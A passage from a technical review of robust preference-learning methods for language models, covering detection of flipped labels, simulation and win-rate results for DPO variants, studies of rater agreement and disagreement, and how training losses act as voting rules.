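Luo and colleagues derive how well any method could detect a flip from a single label, even if it knew the true margin d. Suppose that flipped and unflipped are equally likely beforehand. An unflipped label favors the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one does so with probability σ(−|d|). The best rule calls a label flipped whenever it favors the worse response, and the rule is wrong with probability

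1/(1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers the lower-reward response 27 percent of the time when the reward difference |d| is 1, 12 percent when it is 2 and 2 percent when it is 4. Near a tie, a flipped label looks the same as a genuine preference for the lower-reward response.

Flips are usually rarer than that, which makes them harder to identify. If 10 percent of labels are flipped, a label for the worse response is probably unflipped unless |d| exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of around log n, which is nearly 10 for 20,000 pairs. Real methods do worse than this limit because they estimate d from the same labels. More raters per pair would help if the raters do not share a bias.

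### Simulations with known flips

In simulations with a linear reward, Luo and colleagues tested random label flips and two kinds of flips that depended on the pair. The first kind was concentrated in pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. The second occurred only in clear cases, where the true margin was at least 3.5 in either direction. They tuned every method on clean validation labels, which real developers rarely have.

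The table includes trimmed logistic regression, a simple filter that drops the worst-fitting labels. The first two columns show the error in the fitted weights relative to the size of the true weights, averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40 percent. The third column shows the angle between the fitted and true weights, which determines the ranking.

| Method | Error, random flips | Error, feature-tied flips | Angle, feature-tied flips | Clear-cut flips found | Correct labels flagged | Flags that were right |
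|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.63 | 0.67 | 34° | – | – | – |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 34° | – | – | – |
| Exact likelihood | 0.39 | 0.53 | 33° | – | – | – |
| Trimmed logistic | 0.41 | 0.56 | 33° | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO | 0.39 | 0.54 | 33° | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 0.38 | 0.53 | 32° | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Fit to clean labels | 0.16 | 0.17 | 9° | – | – | – |

RW-DPO had the lowest error under both random and feature-tied flips, but the exact likelihood with a single, well-tuned ε came within 0.004 each time. RW-DPO's per-pair weights were more useful when there were no flips. Its error was 0.18 in that case, close to DPO's 0.16, while the exact likelihood's was 0.31 because it assumed errors that did not exist.

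RW-DPO works very well on clear-cut flips, as the detection limit suggests, though the simple filter does about as well. Feature-tied flips are harder, and no method recovers much of the direction lost to them. RW-DPO's angle is less than two degrees better than DPO's and 23 degrees worse than that of a fit to clean labels. At a flip rate of 40 percent, every method is off by about 58 or 59 degrees.

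### Where the corrections fell in a language model

Luo and colleagues also included both margin-based methods in their test of a small Qwen model on randomly flipped UltraFeedback labels. As before, a win rate of 50 percent means a method did as well as DPO on clean labels. With 30 percent of labels flipped, rDPO's win rate had fallen to 40.0 percent. The last two columns of the table show how much of each method's total correction fell on flipped pairs.

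| Flip rate | Win rate: PLC-DPO | Win rate: RW-DPO | On flipped pairs: PLC-DPO | On flipped pairs: RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8 | 52.8 | – | – |
| 10% | 53.7 | 53.4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 54.2 | 53.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 51% |

Neither PLC-DPO's win rate nor RW-DPO's fell as the flip rate rose. But PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs exactly as often as random corrections would, and its win rates still matched RW-DPO's. Although RW-DPO identified flips more accurately, it flagged only about 30 percent of them, along with 11 to 13 percent of the correct labels.

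Finding the wrong labels can't fully explain these win rates, because both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, and both were less accurate than DPO on clean test pairs. With 30 percent of labels flipped, their accuracy was about 61 percent, compared with 65 percent for DPO. One possible explanation for the win rates is that ignoring contradicted labels lets the remaining margins grow, which moves the model further from the reference, as a smaller β would. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting enlarges the margins. As with rDPO, a DPO run with a smaller β would help test this explanation.

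The figures for PLC-DPO need caution because Luo and colleagues recalculated its corrections from the final model, which had seen every flipped label twice and may have memorized many of them. A memorized flip has a positive margin, so it looks clean. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights over a whole training run with 20 percent of labels flipped, and found an average flipped weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

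### PLC-DPO's own stress tests

Cho and colleagues trained the same kind of 1.5-billion-parameter model for one epoch on randomly flipped labels. They compared its responses on the Vicuna benchmark with those of DPO trained on clean labels:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
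| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |

Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and PLC-DPO's score varied by 7 points between training seeds. PLC-DPO clearly leads Dr. DPO and RE-PO, but its lead over ROPO is less clear. On two other datasets with 30 percent of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3 and 69.5 percent of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels, and ROPO won 69.3 and 68.7 percent.

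To test the effect of ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO trained on the same data was 58.3 percent with no pairs replaced and 68.5 percent with 30 percent replaced. The win rate of RE-PO, which has no tied state, rose from 46.8 to 51.6 percent.

The tied state itself seems to explain little of this. When a PLC-DPO model trained on the original data scored the added ties, their average tied weight was 0.094, compared with 0.084 for ordinary pairs. The flipped weight differed more, at 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for ordinary pairs. In a separate ablation without added ties, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 57.6 percent, and removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6 percent. PLC-DPO probably handles ties mainly by reducing the influence of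 any label that disagrees with the model, as a redescending loss would.

### Self-confirmation

Using a model to judge its own training labels may remove the ones that would have corrected it, as in the example with a lean towards longer answers. After DPO, the labels that the model contradicts most strongly, at a margin of −1.29, favor a response that is both shorter and less accurate. None of these labels is a flip, because every flip in the example favors the longer response. The flips that the model does contradict have a margin of only −0.34.

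A method that downweights contradicted labels therefore downweights honest ones first. If it halves the weight of every label with a margin below −1, the weight on length rises from 0.48 to 0.82, or from 58 to 71 percent of the weight on accuracy. The same honest labels now have a margin of −1.99, so the next round will downweight them even more. Luo and colleagues describe the same failure in general terms, explaining that flips tied to a feature can pull the initial DPO fit in the wrong direction even when they are a minority, and that RW-DPO then stays near that fit.

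Cho and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that PLC-DPO avoids the problem. Only 1.9 percent of the total correction happened in the first fifth of training, when the model's judgments are least reliable. The flipped weight ranked a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one about 73 percent of the time, whether the initial phase of plain DPO lasted for 7 or 30 percent of training. On 8,000 clean pairs, the flipped weight also predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the dataset's label, ranking a random pair with disagreement above a random pair without it 78 percent of the time.

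The first two findings make it unlikely that early, accidental mistakes compound. They provide little evidence about a shared bias, because starting with a longer period of plain DPO only trains the raters' bias into the model more thoroughly. Agreement with a separate reward model is better evidence, but that model belongs to the same Skywork family as the judge in most of the win-rate tests, and it may also favor length or confident wording. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors.

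A direct test would flip only labels that favor the shorter response, as in the example, and measure how much weight the trained model gives to length. If that weight were larger under PLC-DPO or RW-DPO than under plain DPO, self-confirmation would be the likely cause.

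## What studies of real preference datasets show about disagreement

Flip experiments start from labels treated as correct. Ordinary preference data have no such labels, so the closest substitute is to have several people judge the same pair. Studies that do this find a great deal of disagreement, much of which looks like differing tastes or near-ties. Hardly any researchers have gone back to ask raters which labels they would withdraw.

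### How often raters agree

The best-known agreement rates come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. MultiPref, a larger dataset, has 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref to examine whether the choice of raters changes the labels.

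In two smaller checks, *TaP* (2025) had people re-label 300 random samples from its preference data, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas. Among these studies, only *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked the same people twice. Its participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, with one answer in each pair drawing on stored personal details. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

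| Comparison | What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, two raters | Same verdict, ties included | 63% |
| MT-Bench, two raters | Same winner, ties left out | 81% |
| MultiPref, two experts | Same verdict | 50% |
| *TaP*, two raters | Same preference | almost 80% |
| Research ideas, two raters | Same verdict, ties included | 44% |
| Research ideas, two raters | No opposite winners | 90% |
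| Chatbot answers, same rater after three days | Same winner | 68% |

Ties account for much of the disagreement between raters. When pairs of raters compared research ideas, they gave the same verdict less than half the time, but they picked opposite winners in only a tenth of cases. In the remaining disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner.

The definition of disagreement matters just as much. *Diverging Preferences* counts 39 percent of MultiPref pairs as diverging, after setting aside those on which raters had at most slight preferences. Cho and colleagues class 42 percent of the same pairs as unanimous. Jha's figures imply that all four raters gave the same verdict on only about 21 percent.

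It also matters who the raters are. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd's on 23.6 percent of these pairs, including 9.2 percent where the two groups chose opposite winners. Both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref identically because their differences mostly canceled out in the averages. The harm to training is probably less than the pair-level disagreement suggests but more than the identical rankings suggest, because a loss function acts on individual pairs while a reward model does some averaging across similar ones. Jha did not train a reward model.

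### Asking the same rater twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters chose the same side again in 68 percent of comparisons. If every change were independent noise, each judgment would depart from the rater's usual choice about 20 percent of the time. The real rate of reversal is lower, because moves to "about the same" also counted as changes.

People in the memory study agreed with themselves less often than MT-Bench raters agreed with one another. This may be because the memory study compared two answers from the same model, while MT-Bench compared GPT-4 with models as weak as LLaMA-13B.

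*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for the same problem in scores. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored the same exchange ("Hello", answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair scored by one person, 20 percent had scores at least 15 points apart. The paper also classified 44 exact repeats with gaps that large. It judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot, and only four resulted from failures such as careless reading.

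The same paper finds that raters' consistency is related to the ratings they give. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, filtering raters by consistency may also change which opinions the data represent.

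### Where "20 to 40 percent noise" comes from

Papers on robust losses often begin by stating that 20 to 40 percent of preference labels are noisy. *ROPO* applies this figure to both human and AI labels, citing Gao and colleagues among others. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts, and support the range with a table of earlier results. Only one row of that table covers human raters, and it gives 19 to 37 percent for MT-Bench.

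The 19 and 37 percent disagreement rates are the agreement rates of 81 and 63 percent subtracted from 100. They measure how often two people differed, and nobody checked either person's choice against a ground truth. The 37 percent also includes every case in which one rater saw a tie and the other a winner. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, but the MT-Bench researchers chose graduate students because they considered them more skilled than crowd workers. The other rows describe AI judges and reward models, so they aren't evidence about human error.

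A disagreement rate can also overstate how many labels go against the majority. If two raters name different winners 19 percent of the time, then between 11 and 19 percent of individual labels go against the majority, and those labels are not necessarily wrong. The lower figure applies if raters are equally likely to disagree on every pair, and the higher one if all the disagreement comes from pairs that split raters evenly.

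In a small test of rater error, the MT-Bench researchers showed raters GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. Raters called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on 15 percent of votes excluding ties and 34 percent including them, so raters would have revised roughly 5 to 12 percent of their labels. This estimate is crude, because a fluent argument can talk people out of a sound judgment and raters never reconsidered mistakes that GPT-4 shared. But it comes from asking the raters themselves, and it is far below 20 to 40 percent.

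### Ten reasons for disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of why raters differ. It uses two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. It was first released with only averaged scores, and the paper published the individual ones. Raters diverged on 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

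The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
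| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotator error. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a sensible person could choose either. Another prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a server and the other displays a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the instruction.

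The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete because the table has no category for a rater who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses, which some raters missed or forgave. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a reason for a disagreement, even when the real cause was a rater's haste. Applying the same categories to pairs on which raters agreed would show how often such differences occur without causing disagreement. Three of the researchers independently categorized 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

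The results show that a sizable share of disagreement has a plausible reason, but not how many of the raters involved would make the same choice again.

### How reward models score split pairs

In theory, a logistic loss fits a margin near zero when raters are divided. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It trained one version on majority labels and another on every individual label, then scored 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

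Training on every label made the model less confident on all types of pairs. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, its average probability for the preferred response was 0.67, compared with 0.79 after training on majority labels. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 0.58 and 0.66. With either training method, the size of the margin did not help identify which pairs had divided raters. Given one strongly split pair and one agreed pair, it identified the split pair 44 percent of the time after training on all labels and 46 percent after training on majority labels, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

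For a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's averaged scores, the average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better response, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they were strongly split. Responses that divide people tend to be very different from each other, and the model seems to turn that difference into a large score margin. The proof that a logistic loss recovers vote shares assumes that the model can predict each pair's vote share, which these models evidently could not do, even when trained on several votes per pair.

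The paper's alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It trains on all the labels, including ties and the distinction between slight and strong preferences, by matching the predicted distribution of labels to the observed one. On MultiPref, this raised the detection of split pairs to 62 percent with no loss of accuracy, which is better than chance but would still miss a large share of them.

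AI judges behave much like the reward models. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard prompt picked a winner on 73 percent of pairs where raters agreed and 74 percent of pairs where they diverged. When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68 percent of the time. The win rates in the flip experiments therefore partly reflect how an AI judge decides questions people disagree about.

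### Audits that flag a quarter of the labels

Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO, their redescending loss, to Anthropic's HH dialogues without flipping any labels. The method estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong. When they removed the suspect pairs and retrained, a GPT-4-class judge preferred the results for every loss they tried.

*RLTHF* (2025) found the same proportion with a simpler method. It trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25 percent of the HH labels and 20 percent of those in a set of Reddit summaries. It then used the reversed labels as ground truth. Cho and colleagues likewise report that 22.9 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, to which they had added no noise, conflicted with the preferences predicted by a separate reward model.

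Counts of the labels that a model contradicts include minority tastes as well as errors. If careful raters split 75–25 on every pair, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would contradict a quarter of the labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the labels that Hölder-DPO removed and print two of them. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses to each question offer some help, and the rater preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues argue that the more informative response should win on helpfulness, so the label must be flipped. But the dataset's criteria also include harmlessness, and the raters were right on that criterion. If labels like these are common among those removed, deleting them could raise the scores given by a judge that rewards helpfulness, even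 if every label was correct.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO against human disagreement more directly by computing its clean, flipped and tied weights for MultiPref with a model that had never trained on that dataset. The average tied weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divergent pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. (Their table gives the divergent group as 1.6 percent below the unanimous one, but these averages put it 11 percent above.) The averages are in the expected order, and with thousands of pairs the differences are statistically clear. But they are so small that PLC-DPO would treat a pair that divides people almost exactly as it treats one on which they agree. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights are not an audit of the labels.

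### Does disagreement shrink as the quality gap grows?

The logistic link implies that raters disagree about close pairs and agree about clear ones. Direct tests are scarce, and their results conflict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* appears to confirm the prediction. GPT-4 agreed with human raters about 70 percent of the time when the two models had similar win rates, and almost always when their win rates were far apart. Part of this pattern follows from the win rates alone. If GPT-4 and the raters each choose model A in 95 percent of pairs, they must agree on at least 90 percent of pairs, whatever their reasons.

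Jha found no such trend. He divided MultiPref pairs into thirds by the quality gap between the two models, and the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48, 50 and 51 percent of pairs, from the smallest gap to the largest. But a majority of two people requires a tie-breaking rule whenever they disagree, and the experts disagreed on half the pairs. The three percentages are close to the overall rate Jha reports for one such rule (49.8 percent) and far above the rate for pairs that need no rule (23.6 percent). An arbitrary rule that decides so many cases could hide a real trend.

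In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 74 percent of the time when they repeated the comparison, compared with 59 percent for "slightly better". The link predicts a difference in this direction, but with 46 and 29 comparisons, it could be chance. If the 74 percent is accurate, raters didn't repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time.

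*Diverging Preferences* reports the finding that is hardest to reconcile with the link. If disagreement came only from small quality gaps, raters on opposite sides should mostly report slight preferences. Yet in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Near-ties can't easily explain this, but slips and real differences of opinion can. To separate these two explanations, researchers could make one response in each pair worse by a known amount, have many people judge the pairs, and then ask the same people again.

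### Seventy raters against thirty

In the earlier example about Australia's capital, answer A gives only the name and answer B adds a paragraph of history. Suppose 70 percent of raters always prefer A because they want the fact, and the other 30 percent always prefer B because they want the context. Everyone reads carefully, so no label is wrong.

The table shows the margin at which each loss settles with unlimited labels. The last two columns give the odds that a DPO-style model writes A rather than B, if the reference model gives them equal probability.

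| Loss | Margin for A | Odds, β = 1 | Odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or Brier | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Squared error on margins (IPO) | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Smoothing (cDPO), ε = 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.9 to 1 | 760 to 1 |
| Correction (rDPO), ε = 0.1 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,000 to 1 |
| Sigmoid, or Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

As before, the logistic loss fits the log-odds of the vote share, and the sigmoid loss fits only the majority's preference. Squared error reaches 40 percent of its maximum margin. The rDPO correction is right when a tenth of the labels are flipped, but here it exaggerates the majority because it treats some of the minority's votes as errors.

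The last column shows that a model's margin can represent disagreement accurately even when its responses do not. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the margin of a model trained with the logistic loss reflects that 30 percent of people want the long answer, but the model almost never writes it. The same β means different things under different losses, so the column does not rank the losses. It does show that the strength of the penalty can affect how well responses represent a minority more than the shape of the loss does.

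The loss also affects what happens before training settles. Suppose the margin for A has overshot to 2, perhaps because most similar prompts favored short answers. Under the logistic loss, labels for B then outweigh labels for A, and the average pull back is 0.18. The Brier score, which redescends, pulls back by only 0.04 because it gives less weight to labels the model rates as improbable, here those for B. The sigmoid loss still pulls toward A, by an average of 0.04. *ROPO* would go further and delete the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. All of these would be labels for B, and even if none were mistakes, the minority would shrink from 30 percent of the data to 12.5 percent.

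### Losses as voting rules

With more than two responses, the loss can change which one comes out on top. Suppose every pair is compared equally often, and let q(i, j) be the share of raters who prefer response i to response j. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's reward satisfies

Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ q(i, j)

where both sums run over all the other responses j. The left side rises with r(i), so the response with the highest average vote share gets the highest reward. Ranking by average vote share is the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that preference learning follows the Borda count when raters differ in ways that the data do not record.

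Suppose 70 percent of raters rank four responses A, B, C, D, and 30 percent rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 70 to 30, so its average vote share is 70 percent. B loses to A but beats C and D unanimously, so it averages 77 percent. The logistic loss therefore places B first, with a reward about 0.27 above A's. That gap implies that 43 percent of raters prefer A to B, but 70 percent do. Squared error on margins also puts B first. The sigmoid loss puts A first, because the order A, B, C, D matches the majority on every pair.

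Neither result is a mistake, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the favorite of most raters and the last choice of the rest. A developer who picks a loss because it is robust to flipped labels is also choosing between these results, probably without meaning to.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) analyze loss-based reward learning as a voting rule and show that it can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen with a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, when rewards must be linear in fixed features. The Borda result does not apply in this case because it assumes that each response can have any reward.

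### Soft labels, ties and separate raters

A soft label replaces the single recorded winner with the vote share, so a pair whose raters split 70–30 has a target of 0.7. With only a recorded winner, training would have to estimate that share from similar pairs. Soft labels cost more because each pair needs several raters, and a few raters give only a rough estimate of the share. *Diverging Preferences* suggests that the extra votes help most when the model has a separate output for how divided people are.

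Allowing ties is cheaper. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18 percent of the retained judgments were ties, which would otherwise have become arbitrary votes. Ties and even splits both have a target margin of zero under the logistic loss, but either response will do in a tie, whereas each response disappoints half the users in an even split. When users are evenly split, a model might do better to ask them what they want.

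Separate rewards for different raters or groups would keep that information. The expert and crowd labels in MultiPref are a good candidate, since no single reward can match both groups on pairs where all the experts prefer one response and all the crowd workers prefer the other. The usual alternative is to estimate each rater's reliability, as *RE-PO* does. In the example of the short and long answers, this would probably give the 30 percent low reliability estimates, because they keep disagreeing with a model that follows the majority.

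The objection to all three is that some labels are mistakes, and a soft label treats a careless click as an opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behavior. In PRISM, one person gave a score of 1 on one occasion and 47 on another to a response that only repeated the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* separates objective preferences, whose labels are uncontroversial, from subjective ones. A dissenting vote on an objective preference is much easier to call an error.

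Rare, random errors change soft labels only slightly. If 5 percent of the votes on the two answers about Australia's capital are flipped, the recorded share falls from 70 to 68 percent and the logistic margin from 0.85 to 0.75. Errors that raters share are more serious, because more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. On the MultiPref pairs where two agreeing experts and two agreeing crowd workers chose opposite winners, one group may have been wrong about the facts. If the crowd workers were wrong, hiring more of them would not have revealed the error.
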